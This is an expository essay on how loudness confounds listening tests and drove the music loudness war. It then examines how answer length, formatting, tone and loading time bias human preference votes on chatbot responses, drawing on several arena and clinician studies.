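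Two clips with the same meter reading can differ in how loud they sound. Pure tones are an extreme example. According to the equal-loudness contours, a 63 Hz tone must reach about 86 dB to sound as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 60 dB. K-weighting lowers the 63 Hz tone by only about 3 dB relative to the 1,000 Hz tone, so a meter would give both tones the same reading when the 63 Hz tone is at about 63 dB. At that level, the 63 Hz tone is below 30 phons, while the 1,000 Hz tone is at 60.

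The meter works much better on music, which spreads its energy over many frequencies. Free TV Australia describes BS.1770 as a good approximation to human perception. But the error probably runs in the same direction for clips with a lot of deep bass. The meter gives the bass too much weight, so the engineer turns the clip down too far and puts it at a disadvantage.

A loudness match also holds only near the playback level at which it was made, because bass loses loudness faster than the midrange when the volume goes down. A bass-heavy clip that matched a voice at laboratory volume will therefore sound too quiet on a laptop at low volume.

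Changes in loudness over time cause a different problem. Suppose clip A is steady at −14 LUFS and clip B also measures −14 LUFS overall, but B's second half is 6 dB louder than its first. B's first half must then be at about −18 LUFS and its second at about −12 LUFS. A listener who switches between the clips early on will hear A as clearly louder, but near the end B will sound louder. If the gap between B's halves were 15 dB, the relative gate would discard the quiet half, and the measurement would include only the loud half.

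More elaborate models of hearing don't determine which single loudness value is right. ISO 532-3 (ISO, 2023), a method for calculating the loudness of time-varying sounds, doesn't cover the overall loudness of varying sounds longer than 5 seconds, and most clips in preference tests are longer than that.

Experimenters can reduce these errors by choosing short, steady excerpts, fixing the playback volume, and having several people check the metered match by ear from both directions. If the test is meant to compare clips that differ in spectrum or dynamics, some mismatch will remain, so a narrow win for one clip is weak evidence of better quality.

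### Generated music and audio

Developers of music generators rely on preference tests because there is usually no original recording to compare against. They also use automatic scores, most commonly the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of a collection of real music. Lower scores are better.

Loudness also affects FAD. *BNMusic* (2025), which presents a system that blends background noise into generated music, reports a test of four methods' outputs at various levels between −24 and −3 LUFS. Every method got its best FAD between −18 and −12 LUFS. *BNMusic* suggests that this range may be the most comfortable for the human ear, but most of the reference music was also in this range, which is enough to explain the result. A developer could therefore improve a system's FAD just by changing the gain.

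Reports of preference tests don't always give enough detail to rule out a loudness effect. *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings* (2026), which adjusts the tonal balance of existing music, does report loudness normalisation, meaning that each clip gets a constant gain to bring it to a common loudness. Eight experienced listeners heard pairs of clips of about 7 seconds and were asked "Which one do you prefer?" The researchers normalised the clips so that votes would reflect tonal balance and not level, and ran each comparison twice in case unsure listeners favoured the letter A or B.

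A test like this needs normalisation because boosting any range of frequencies also makes a clip louder. But the meter is least reliable when clips differ in spectrum, as these do, so small differences in loudness may have remained.

It is less clear whether preference tests of generated music match loudness. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives two examples of large-scale preference testing, both from 2025. Kim and colleagues run a live arena where users vote on pairs of outputs, and Grötschla and colleagues ran a controlled study that also checked which automatic scores agree with listeners. The tutorial doesn't mention whether either project normalised loudness.

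Matching loudness matters more for an arena than for a small test. Suppose one generator always produces clips at about −9 LUFS and another at about −14. The difference in level is the same in every comparison between them, so the organisers can't use the votes to separate its effect from that of quality. Adding more generators doesn't help if each has its own constant level, because a loud generator's advantage becomes part of its score. The organisers have to match the clips' loudness before people vote, or vary it on purpose.

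A preference that disappears when the volume changes is weak evidence that the music is better. Loudness is part of what a generator delivers, which is a reason to leave levels unmatched, but listeners can easily change the volume, and many streaming services normalise it anyway.

Modrzejewski and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for listening tests. On playback, they ask authors to state:

- the playback device and the loudness normalisation
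- the sample rate and length of the excerpts, and whether they come from longer outputs
- whether the study compares systems in their native formats or in a standard one

They also recommend using the same playback equipment and loudness procedure for every system, hiding the systems' names, and randomising the order for each listener. They consider MUSHRA suitable when a meaningful reference exists, such as when a system processes an existing recording. For free generation, they consider preference tests more suitable.

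The protocol sets no target level or tolerance, so a paper that says only "we normalised loudness" would seem to satisfy it. To let readers judge the match, the paper would also need to report the meter, the target in LUFS, and the largest remaining loudness difference between two clips.

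## The loudness war and loudness normalisation

Experimenters match loudness so that a clip can't win just by being louder. For most of the history of recorded music, nobody matched the loudness of records played one after another on a jukebox or the radio, so producers had a reason to make each record louder than its rivals. The resulting competition became known as the loudness war. *The Loudness War* (Vickers, 2010) traces it to a belief that louder is better.

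### How producers made records louder

Jukebox owners in the 1940s often set the volume once and left it, so a louder record stood out. From the 1950s, producers also asked for louder singles to catch the attention of radio programme directors. Vinyl limited how loud a record could be. The first version of *Led Zeppelin II* was so loud that some needles couldn't follow the groove, and the label recalled it.

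The compact disc, which arrived in the 1980s, has a stricter limit: no peak can go above full scale, which engineers write as 0 dBFS (decibels relative to full scale). Once the highest peak of a song reaches full scale, gain alone can't make the song louder. Engineers can still raise the average level by reducing the peaks and then turning everything up. They do this mostly in mastering, the last stage of production before release, with these tools:

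- Compression turns the signal down whenever it passes a threshold. At a ratio of 2:1, a sound 10 dB over the threshold comes out 5 dB over.
- Limiting is compression with a very high ratio, so almost nothing gets past the threshold.
- Clipping simply cuts the peaks off.

Croghan (2013), in *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids*, shows how much limiting raises the average level of a recording. She put an unmastered rock recording through a commercial limiter at five thresholds. A lower threshold means more limiting, and the limiter automatically adds gain to make up for it. The average level in this table is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared sample.

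| Limiter threshold | Average level | Rise from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limiting | −20.8 dBFS | |
| −8 dBFS | −12.9 dBFS | 7.9 dB |
| −12 dBFS | −9.2 dBFS | 3.7 dB |
| −16 dBFS | −6.8 dBFS | 2.5 dB |
| −20 dBFS | −5.7 dBFS | 1.1 dB |
| −24 dBFS | −5.4 dBFS | 0.3 dB |

The first step raises the loudness with little limiting, partly because the recording's peaks started 4 dB below full scale. In the last step, the limiter cuts another 4 dB off the peaks, but the music gets only 0.3 dB louder.

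Digital limiters that detect peaks in advance went into mass production in 1994, and levels rose quickly. The average rock song of the 1980s had an RMS level of about −16.8 dBFS. Many tracks on Oasis's *(What's the Story) Morning Glory?* (1995) averaged −8 dBFS, which was rare at the time. Croghan measured an average of −7.2 dBFS across five commercial rock and pop recordings from 2006 to 2011. Four classical recordings from 2000 to 2008 averaged −19.8 dBFS, so the loudness war seems not to have affected classical music. These samples are small. Common ways of calculating RMS also differ by 3 dB, but this difference is too small to explain a rise of nearly 10 dB in rock.

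Old songs that people still play may also be unrepresentative of their time. In Scientific American's *Is Pop Music Evolving, or Is It Just Getting Louder?*, Joan Serrà, who led a study of trends in pop music over several decades, accepted that this was possible but pointed out that the same trends appear within short periods such as 1997 to 2007, when this bias should be small.

Comparing different releases of the same song avoids this problem. On his website, Vickers compares two releases of Chris Isaak's "Wicked Game" by their DR value, which is roughly the gap in decibels between the peaks and the average level of the loudest passages. The value fell from 13 on the 1989 album to 7 on a 2006 compilation, where the bass audibly distorts in the chorus. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) gives a similar example, Nirvana's "Something in the Way". In the choruses of the 2021 remaster,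 the peaks run flat along a limit of −0.3 dBFS, while another edition leaves headroom above them.

The best-known example is Metallica's *Death Magnetic* (2008). The CD's average level is so high that the peaks clip, and customers and engineers complained about the distortion. The video game *Guitar Hero III* had the same songs with less compression and clipping, and some people who had bought the CD went looking for the game's version. This is only weak evidence about what listeners prefer, because these fans knew which version they were hearing and we don't know how many others were happy with the CD.

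Researchers and mastering engineers disagree somewhat about what music lost. Emmanuel Deruty and Damien Tardieu analysed recordings from a 45-year span. The gap between peaks and average level shrank considerably between 1985 and 2010, but the difference between loud and quiet passages stayed about the same. On this account, limiting flattened drum hits more than it evened out verses and choruses. The mastering engineers Ian Shepherd and Bob Katz replied that the peak-to-average gap is the better guide to how dynamic a recording sounds. Deruty's analysis also suggested that the trend had peaked around 2005.

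### The game between producers

Vickers analyses the loudness war with game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In an example with invented numbers, two producers each choose between a dynamic master and a loud one. If one record is louder, it gains 2 points of attention and the other loses 2. A loud master also loses 1 point because heavy limiting makes it sound worse.

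| | B dynamic | B loud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dynamic | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B +1 |
| A loud | A +1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by going loud whether B stays dynamic (+1 instead of 0) or goes loud (−1 instead of −2). The same holds for B, so both go loud and get −1 each, when they could have had 0 each by staying dynamic.

More generally, let g be the attention that a record gains by being louder and c the loss from limiting. If g is greater than c, each producer does better by making the record loud, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both lose c. Anyone who tunes a product to win side-by-side votes, including a developer of language models, faces similar incentives.

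Real producers also choose how loud to go, so they can keep outdoing each other by a decibel until one more would harm the sound more than the extra attention is worth. This point seems to arrive because, in Croghan's limiter figures, each further decibel requires cutting the peaks more than the last one did.

The remedy for the loudness war depends on whether louder recordings actually sell better. In a shorter version of the paper from 2011, Vickers names the belief that they do as the underlying cause. If the belief is false, convincing producers of this would be enough to end the war. If it's true, a well-informed producer would still make loud recordings, and only something that affects all producers at once would help.

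### Loudness and sales

Vickers presents evidence against the assumption that loudness is significantly correlated with listener preference and sales rankings. In a 2008 master's thesis at the London College of Music, Dave Viney found no evidence of a significant correlation between loudness and commercial success.

This evidence counts only weakly against the idea that loudness makes hits. Sales also depend on the song, the artist's fame and the marketing budget, which can easily hide a small effect of loudness. If nearly every record in the charts is loud, loudness varies little, which makes any correlation with sales hard to detect. In the payoff table, neither producer gains an advantage when both go loud. We would therefore expect a weak correlation among released records even if the first producer to go quiet would be at a disadvantage. A better test would be to release the same song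 at two levels to similar audiences.

Critics can also object that Vickers set out to oppose the practice. His paper ends with recommendations for de-escalating the war, and he has urged Apple to turn on Sound Check, the loudness normalisation in iTunes, by default. A campaigner might choose evidence selectively, so a sales analysis by someone with no stake in the answer would be better.

Vickers has published evidence against himself, at least on side issues. His website links to studies that contradict a footnote in the paper, and it describes a 2011 talk in which Susan Rogers questioned parts of his argument. He had assumed that hearing damage depends on total sound energy, which would make compressed music more harmful. Rogers cited work suggesting that short, sharp peaks do more damage, and compression reduces those peaks. Vickers writes that he is rethinking that section of the paper,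 though he considers the question open.

### Tests of compression at equal loudness

A heavily limited master is louder than a dynamic one and has flatter peaks. If listeners prefer it, they may like the extra loudness, the compression, or both. Croghan separated the two effects by running the same comparisons with and without matched loudness.

Her 24 listeners, 14 of them musicians, heard 13-second clips of rock and classical music through headphones. Each clip came in six versions, one without limiting and one for each threshold in the table above. Listeners compared every version with every other, in both orders, and marked which they preferred and by how much. In one condition, the more limited versions were louder, as they would be on a playlist without normalisation. In the other, Croghan matched the loudness of the versions using a computer model of hearing.

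| Music | Levels as the limiter left them | Loudness matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | Preference rose down to the −12 dBFS threshold, then levelled off | No effect down to −12 dBFS, then preference fell |
| Classical | Preference rose down to about −12 dBFS, then fell | No effect at −8 dBFS, then preference fell |

The rock clip limited at a −12 dBFS threshold is the clearest case. Its average level was 11.6 dB higher than the unlimited version's, and listeners preferred it. When Croghan removed the difference in loudness, they no longer preferred it. So they had preferred the extra loudness, and this amount of limiting did not affect their preference by itself.

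The dislike of heavy limiting is harder to interpret. To equalise loudness as calculated by the model, Croghan had to set the average level of the most limited rock version 1.6 dB below that of the unlimited one. Listeners then judged the heavily limited versions to be quieter, so the model had probably overcorrected. Some of the votes against heavy limiting may therefore come from the usual preference for the louder version.

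Listeners also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With rock that wasn't matched for loudness, 14 listeners liked limiting up to a point, 9 always preferred more of it, and 1 preferred none. With classical music, the corresponding numbers were 16, 3 and 5. Musical training didn't significantly predict which pattern a listener followed.

Tests with commercial releases have given less clear results. *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde, 2017) describes an experiment in which Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen played 22 music students the original and remastered versions of 15 popular recordings at matched loudness. The students chose the original 54.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. When they heard the same pair again, they changed their minds 46% of the time, close to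 the 50% expected from guessing. The remasters probably differed in other ways too, such as equalisation, and some students may have known the songs.

Many people may not hear moderate limiting once the loudness is equal. In an ABX test by Ronan, Ward and Sazdov, 49 untrained listeners did no better than chance at detecting up to 12 dB of limiting. Croghan's heaviest setting cut the highest peaks by about 20 dB, which may be why her listeners reacted to it. In *The Perception of Hyper-Compression by Mastering Engineers*, 20 mastering engineers correctly discriminated an average of 17 of 24 conditions in an ABX test. The engineers who complain about the loudness war may therefore be hearing damage that much of their audience can't hear.

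The type of compression matters as well. Campbell and colleagues made 13 versions of a 10-second clip of a pop band, all with the same average level. One had no compression, and the other 12 covered every combination of ratio (a gentle 1.8:1 or limiting at 10:1), amount (moderate or heavy) and where the compression was applied (single instruments, groups of instruments or the full mix). Each of 130 listeners compared one version with all 13, including itself, giving 1,690 choices.

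After correction for multiple tests, two versions differed significantly from chance. Listeners chose heavy limiting of the full mix less often than chance, and heavy compression of individual instruments at the gentle ratio more often. The version without compression did not differ significantly from chance. According to the paper's abstract, listeners prefer moderate compression, but they did not choose any of the moderate versions significantly more often than chance.

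Heavy limiting of the full mix is the closest of these to what producers did in the loudness war, and it lost when all versions were equally loud. Heavy compression of single instruments did well, which suggests that some people like what compression does to a sound apart from its volume. The experiment used only one clip, so the result may not hold for other music.

### How normalisation changes the payoff

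With loudness normalisation, a streaming service adjusts every recording to the same target in LUFS, which does for all listeners what level matching does in a laboratory. This sets g to 0 in the payoff table. A loud master then scores −1 and a dynamic one 0, whatever the other producer does, so producers don't need trust or an agreement to choose the dynamic master.

Suppose a loud master measures −8 LUFS and a dynamic master measures −14 LUFS, both with peaks at full scale. A service with a target of −14 LUFS turns the loud master down by 6 dB, which lowers its peaks to −6 dBFS, and plays the dynamic one unchanged. Both now have the same measured loudness, but the dynamic master's peaks are 6 dB higher. Limiting has flattened the loud master's drum hits without making it play any louder than the dynamic one.

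As Houghton (2023), in *Ian Shepherd On Loudness & Dynamics*, reports, YouTube and most music streaming services now normalise loudness. Their targets differ:

| Service | Target |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon Music | −13 LUFS |
| Spotify | −14 LUFS, with −11 and −19 as options for paying users |
| YouTube | −14 LUFS |
| Tidal | −14 or −18 LUFS |
| Apple Music | −16 LUFS |
| YouTube Music | −7 LUFS |

A normalisation target of −7 LUFS leaves a loud master with nearly all its advantage. Some sources list a target of −14 LUFS for SoundCloud, but Production Expert reported in 2024 that the platform doesn't normalise loudness.

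Services can normalise each track separately or apply one gain to a whole album. Album normalisation keeps a quiet ballad quieter than the songs around it. Grimm, working with Tidal, analysed 4.2 million albums and found evidence of the loudness war. Grimm recommended album normalisation at −14 LUFS on mobile devices and −18 LUFS or lower on stationary equipment, and Tidal adopted the recommendation.

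Amazon Music, Tidal and YouTube turn loud recordings down to a target level but don't turn quiet ones up. A master at −20 LUFS therefore sounds quieter than the tracks around it, and a producer gains by raising it to the target but not by going above it. For this reason, Schmahl recommends a loudness between −14 and −16 LUFS for most releases in 2026.

Broadcasters had the same problem with programmes and advertisements. The usual loudness target is now −23 LUFS in Europe and −24 in the United States. To stop loud advertisements, the CALM Act made a voluntary loudness standard compulsory for US television. The Belgian broadcaster VRT used to receive about 140 complaints a year about sound. In 2003, after it introduced a plan to control loudness, it received three.

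### Why many masters are still loud

In 2013 Katz predicted that normalisation would end the loudness war by the middle of 2014, but loud masters are still common. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (2024) found that about 79% of mastered tracks were louder than Spotify's target of −14 LUFS, and 92% were louder than Apple's −16. MusicRadar's *Is mixing and mastering a dying art?*, which appears to cover the same research, reports that the tracks came from DIY musicians and that 57% of the tracks clipped. Amateurs may not represent professional practice, but professionals also release very loud music, such as a new Beatles single that Production Expert lists at −6 LUFS.

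It is unclear whether new releases have become less compressed since services began to normalise loudness. Nobody seems to have published figures for 2025 or 2026 that track new releases year by year. *A LUFS and tonal analysis of top-charting rock and alternative songs* (Stewart, 2025) examines the levels of current hits, but it covers one chart at a single point in time, so it can't show a trend. *A LUFS and tonal analysis of the top-charting holiday songs in 2025* (Stewart, 2025) covers recordings from 1957 to 2014, which are too old to show how recent releases are mastered.

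Producers make loud masters partly because normalisation doesn't reach every listener. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* notes that listeners and devices often bypass or disable it, and Production Expert points to browser players and to Bandcamp, a music shop that doesn't normalise. Still, Stewart's holiday article estimates that about 85% of casual listeners have it switched on. If loudness counts only for the other 15%, g in the invented example falls from 2 to 0.3, well below the cost of 1, so producers would choose dynamic masters.

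But that value of c may be much too high. If most listeners can't hear moderate limiting, as the ABX test with untrained listeners suggests, c is close to zero, and even a small remaining advantage makes a loud master the safer choice.

Engineers may also need to please the clients and record labels who approve a master before release, rather than the audience. Those clients and labels may play the files without normalisation, in which case the louder version keeps its full advantage. Angelo Montrone, an executive at a Sony Music company, wrote in 2006 that engineers were making releases louder to get the attention of industry heads, sometimes against their own wishes.

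Another common justification for compression is that it makes music easier to hear through earbuds in noisy places. Taylor and Miranda tested this and found no evidence for it. They suggest that contemporary music probably doesn't have a wide enough dynamic range for the problem to arise.

Producers and listeners may also have come to like heavy compression. Ronan, Sazdov and Ward argue that such a preference could slow the technique's decline even when normalisation removes the competitive reason for using it. Campbell and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment that shows how such a preference could form. Kirk tested the preferences of 210 college students and then split them into two groups. One group attended thirteen 40-minute sessions of full-range recordings and afterwards chose high-fidelity sound more often. The other group listened to recordings with the bass and treble removed,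 and came to prefer those. In the same way, people who grew up with heavily limited music may vote for it even when the loudness is matched.

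## What votes on text show about length, formatting, tone and waiting time

Streaming services can play every recording at the same loudness, but most platforms that collect votes on text show each answer at its original length. Researchers usually estimate the effect of length afterwards by including length in a regression on the votes. Longer answers win more often in most datasets, but estimates of how much length itself contributes vary widely.

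### An early correction for length

OpenAI researchers encountered the problem in an early project that trained language models on human preferences, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained policies on the reward models' scores. Careless voting is unlikely to explain the results, because the researchers instructed their labelers closely and the labelers agreed with them on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

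People then chose between the policies' summaries and those by the posts' writers. They preferred the largest policy's summaries roughly 70% of the time. But the policies had also learned to write longer summaries than the writers did, because labelers preferred longer ones.

To find out how much length contributed, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a γz term, where z is the log ratio. Setting z to zero gives the expected vote between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the preference for the largest policy fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Since 50% would be an even split, about three quarters of the policy's lead remained.

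Length mattered somewhat more in the comparison with models trained only to imitate human summaries, where it explained about a third of the gap between the largest policy and an imitating model of the same size. These effects are large for such short texts. The human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long and the task called for fewer than 48, so one summary within these limits could be at most twice as long as another.

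Stiennon and colleagues call length a confounding factor, but also say that the right balance between brevity and coverage is part of the task. They told labelers to judge how well a summary conveys the post to someone who can't read it, and a longer summary has room for more of the post's content. When labelers rated separate aspects of quality, the policies had improved most on coverage. Length was therefore probably partly a mediator, so the corrected figure of 65% may be slightly too low.

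In a second test, on news articles, length accounted for most of the difference in ratings between two kinds of summary. Labelers rated summaries made of an article's first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average. They rated human-written highlights, which were about a third shorter, 5.54. A regression predicted that the three-sentence summaries would score 5.68 if they were as long as the highlights, so adjusting for length removes about 80% of the difference.

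The researchers then read the 20 cases in which labelers had favoured the three sentences most strongly. The highlights left out a key point in 13 cases and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. These are good reasons to prefer the longer text. The omissions are partly due to the highlights being shorter, so the correction probably removed some good judgment along with any bias.

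Extra length also helped short summaries more than long ones. Summaries from models that averaged fewer than 180 characters gained 0.3 to 1.28 points for each additional 100 characters, while those from sources that averaged 300 or more gained 0.14 to 0.37 points. Because the effect varies with length, a single γ is too simple here, as it is for playback level.

A follow-up project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and to report which summary had used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on quality. The instruction may be the reason, but the project also used different texts and length limits, which could explain the result too.

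### A gap of 2,000 tokens

Chatbot responses are much longer than these summaries, so their lengths can differ much more. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from a chat application whose users occasionally see two responses side by side, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. The response on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

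The two figures don't add up to 100% because users can also vote "both good" or "both bad", which Scale AI treats as ties. If the side of the screen makes no difference, the longer response wins 67% of the time and the shorter one wins 20%, which leaves 13% for ties. Among votes that pick a winner, the longer response gets 67 out of 87, or 77%. If each tie counts as half a win for each response, as it does in Scale AI's rankings, the longer response gets 73.5%. Published win rates for length can differ by several percentage points just because analysts count ties differently.

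A gap of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, so these figures reveal little about ordinary pairs of answers. They are also raw win rates, not adjusted for which models wrote the responses. The Gemini models wrote the longest responses on average and may have won votes for other reasons. Gaps this large probably arise mostly when users ask for a long piece of work, such as a program or a report, and the shorter response may be incomplete.

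### Slower responses

In a regression that included length and formatting, Scale AI also found that users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. It reported the direction of this effect but not its size.

This is surprising because people generally dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking more deeply, but cautions that a factor missing from the regression could be responsible instead.

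One possible explanation is that slower responses really are better. Some models reason at length before they answer, which delays the response. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without this extended thinking, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, though not consistently on easier ones. The regression gives each model its own score, which accounts for a model that is always slow and always good, but not for one that writes better responses on the prompts where it takes longer.

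The estimated effect of loading time may also include some of the effect of length. Longer responses usually take longer to finish loading, and the regression assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each extra token has the same effect. Randomly delaying identical responses would avoid both problems, but Scale AI's figures come from the delays that users happened to experience.

### The coefficients from Chatbot Arena

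The most widely used estimates come from Li and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena, which the research group behind the site published in August 2024 as LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. With length and formatting in the same regression, the coefficients were:

- 0.249 for length in tokens
- 0.031 for the number of lists
- 0.024 for the number of headers
- 0.019 for the number of bold passages

Each coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation of the relative difference between two answers, measured across all the comparisons. The relative difference is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so an answer of 650 tokens against one of 350 has a relative difference of 0.3. The post doesn't spell out how it then normalises this figure, but *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same method, confirms that the coefficients multiply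 a standardised difference.

The coefficients are on the log-odds scale, so the logistic function converts them to win rates. If two models have equal scores and their answers have the same formatting, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time, which is σ(0.249). An answer that is two standard deviations longer wins 62% of the time. A one-standard-deviation lead in lists, headers or bold passages gives a win rate of less than 51%.

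The post doesn't give the standard deviation, so readers can't tell how many extra tokens produce the 56% win rate. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the 56% would apply to the pair with 650 and 350 tokens. Overlooking the standardisation and multiplying 0.249 by 0.3 would give a win rate of only 52% for the same pair.

Length has a much smaller effect in Chatbot Arena's data than in Scale AI's, where the longer answer won 77% of the decisive votes. At Chatbot Arena's coefficient, length alone would produce that win rate only if the two answers differed in length by almost five standard deviations. The two sites have different users and models, but the main reason is probably that Scale AI's figure is a raw win rate, which includes the effects of everything else that tends to go with a longer answer.

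If the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients also include part of length's effect. The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when length was left out, and the one for bold passages rose from 0.019 to 0.056. Leaving out formatting changed the coefficient for length much less, from 0.249 to 0.267. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting was secondary.

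### Tone and emoji

By 2025, newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April by LMArena, which had taken over the site, tested whether this won them votes. A language model classified the tone of each model's side of the conversation into five categories, from very negative to very positive. The analysts added these categories and the number of emoji to the regression.

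Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, while the coefficient for emoji was close to zero, at −0.0039. Answers with a more positive tone did somewhat better, with coefficients of 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative.

Tone looks much more important in the raw win rates than in the regression, where its coefficients are small. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Part of the gap arises because only the regression controls for length, formatting and differences between models. Scaling may also contribute. If LMArena standardised the tone categories like the other features, a rare tone would get a small coefficient even if it strongly affected votes when it occurred.

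Very negative answers don't fit the pattern. They beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, and their coefficient was close to zero. The post's examples suggest a reason. The very negative answer correctly but bluntly tells a user that a question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge is nonsense. The negative answer scolds the user for an unnecessary detail in a puzzle about sisters, then gets the puzzle wrong. Two examples are weak evidence, but they show that a rude answer can be right or wrong. LMArena acknowledges that tone and quality may be correlated.

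Readers may care about emoji even if the emoji coefficient is zero, because the coefficient averages over all votes and opposing preferences can cancel out. Some readers may like emoji and others dislike them, or readers may welcome them in casual conversation but not in an answer to a legal question.

### Newer estimates

Two analyses from autumn 2026 suggest that formatting can matter as much as length. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point, and people at a conference and online voted on the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it before people voted again. Huang and colleagues fitted the regression separately to each round. Brackets in this table show 95% intervals, which aren't available for the two older analyses.

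| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

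A response with a one-standard-deviation lead in length has a win rate of 54% in the first round and 60% in the second. The first round's interval includes both of Chatbot Arena's values, and the second's includes the 2024 value but narrowly excludes the 2025 one, so the length effects may well be similar. The difference is clearer for lists, where both intervals lie entirely above the earlier estimates. RSI Arena counts individual list items, which may account for some of that difference.

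In the first round, the longer answer had a raw win rate of 72% in decisive votes, yet the regression's interval for the length coefficient includes zero. The models differed greatly in how much they wrote, and the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a median answer of only 61 tokens, did badly. It may have lost because the model was weak, its answers were short or they lacked formatting, and the 795 votes in the analysis aren't enough to separate these effects reliably.

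In the second round, the same model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The gap between its rating and that of a higher-rated reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35, even with length and formatting controlled. The model may have become better, or the control may have missed part of the benefit of writing more, since longer answers have room for much more useful content.

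The French Compar:IA data are much larger, with 127,092 votes in the fullest regression. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation lead in length raises the odds of winning by 8.3%, which would turn a 50% chance of winning into 52%. The same lead in bold text raises the odds by 11.0%, enough to turn 50% into 53%. Emoji raise the odds by only 3.3%, in line with their weak effect on Chatbot Arena.

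These numbers are on a different scale from those in the table, so the two can't be compared directly. Zilinskas and colleagues also control for more features, including vocabulary variety, measured as the average share of different words in a moving window of 50 tokens. Vocabulary variety had a larger effect than length or bold text, raising the odds by 16.8%, and was nearly unrelated to answer length. Readers can't see it at a glance, as they can with bold text. It may be a sign of better writing, in which case controlling for it would remove a real difference in quality.

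Formatting features are hard to separate from one another as well. In regressions that left out length, headers raised the odds of winning by 22.3% when they were the only formatting feature included, but by 9.1% when bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks were included too. The estimate for lists similarly fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. An answer with headers usually has bold text and lists too, so a study that measures only one of these features will exaggerate its effect.

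The effects also depend on the type of conversation. In Compar:IA, bold text had a substantially smaller effect in conversations with several turns. In August 2025, the *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) reported that style affected votes differently for answers with web search than for ordinary chat. For the time being, Arena stopped adjusting its search rankings for style.

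Order effects also differ between settings. In Compar:IA, the model on the left won 49.94% of decisive votes, so being on the left gave no advantage. But in 2026 Arena began to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that those votes favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena doesn't explain why, but perhaps people who came to chat take less care over a vote they didn't ask for.

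### Clinicians' votes and safety

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (August 2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians on answers to medical questions. The clinicians didn't know which models had written the answers. The answers they preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected.

Clinicians also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure. GPT-OSS 120B came first in the votes but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B came second to last and failed in 6.8%. The models answered different sets of questions, and some were given much harder ones that involved interpreting heart traces and other images, so the failure rates can't show which model is safer.

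About 50% of the ratings for long answers were failures on accuracy, compared with 24% for short ones, so a clinician can't treat length as a sign of safety. Length itself may not make answers worse, because difficult cases probably call for longer answers and also produce more errors.

The most useful evidence comes from 5,168 votes in which the same clinician had rated both answers:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated worse |
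| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues combine the last two columns and correctly conclude that 39% to 46% of votes carry no positive safety signal on a given criterion. In most of those votes, the clinician considered the two answers equally safe, so something else decided the choice. When clinicians rated one answer as more harmless, they chose it 93% of the time. For accuracy the figure is 97%. These percentages may be too high, since people who have picked a favourite may adjust their ratings to match. Even so, they are not evidence that clinicians often choose an answer they know to be dangerous.

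A vote seems to be a poor guide to safety, mainly because it doesn't show whether both answers were safe or both dangerous. A model can win many votes with bad answers if the competing answers are also bad.

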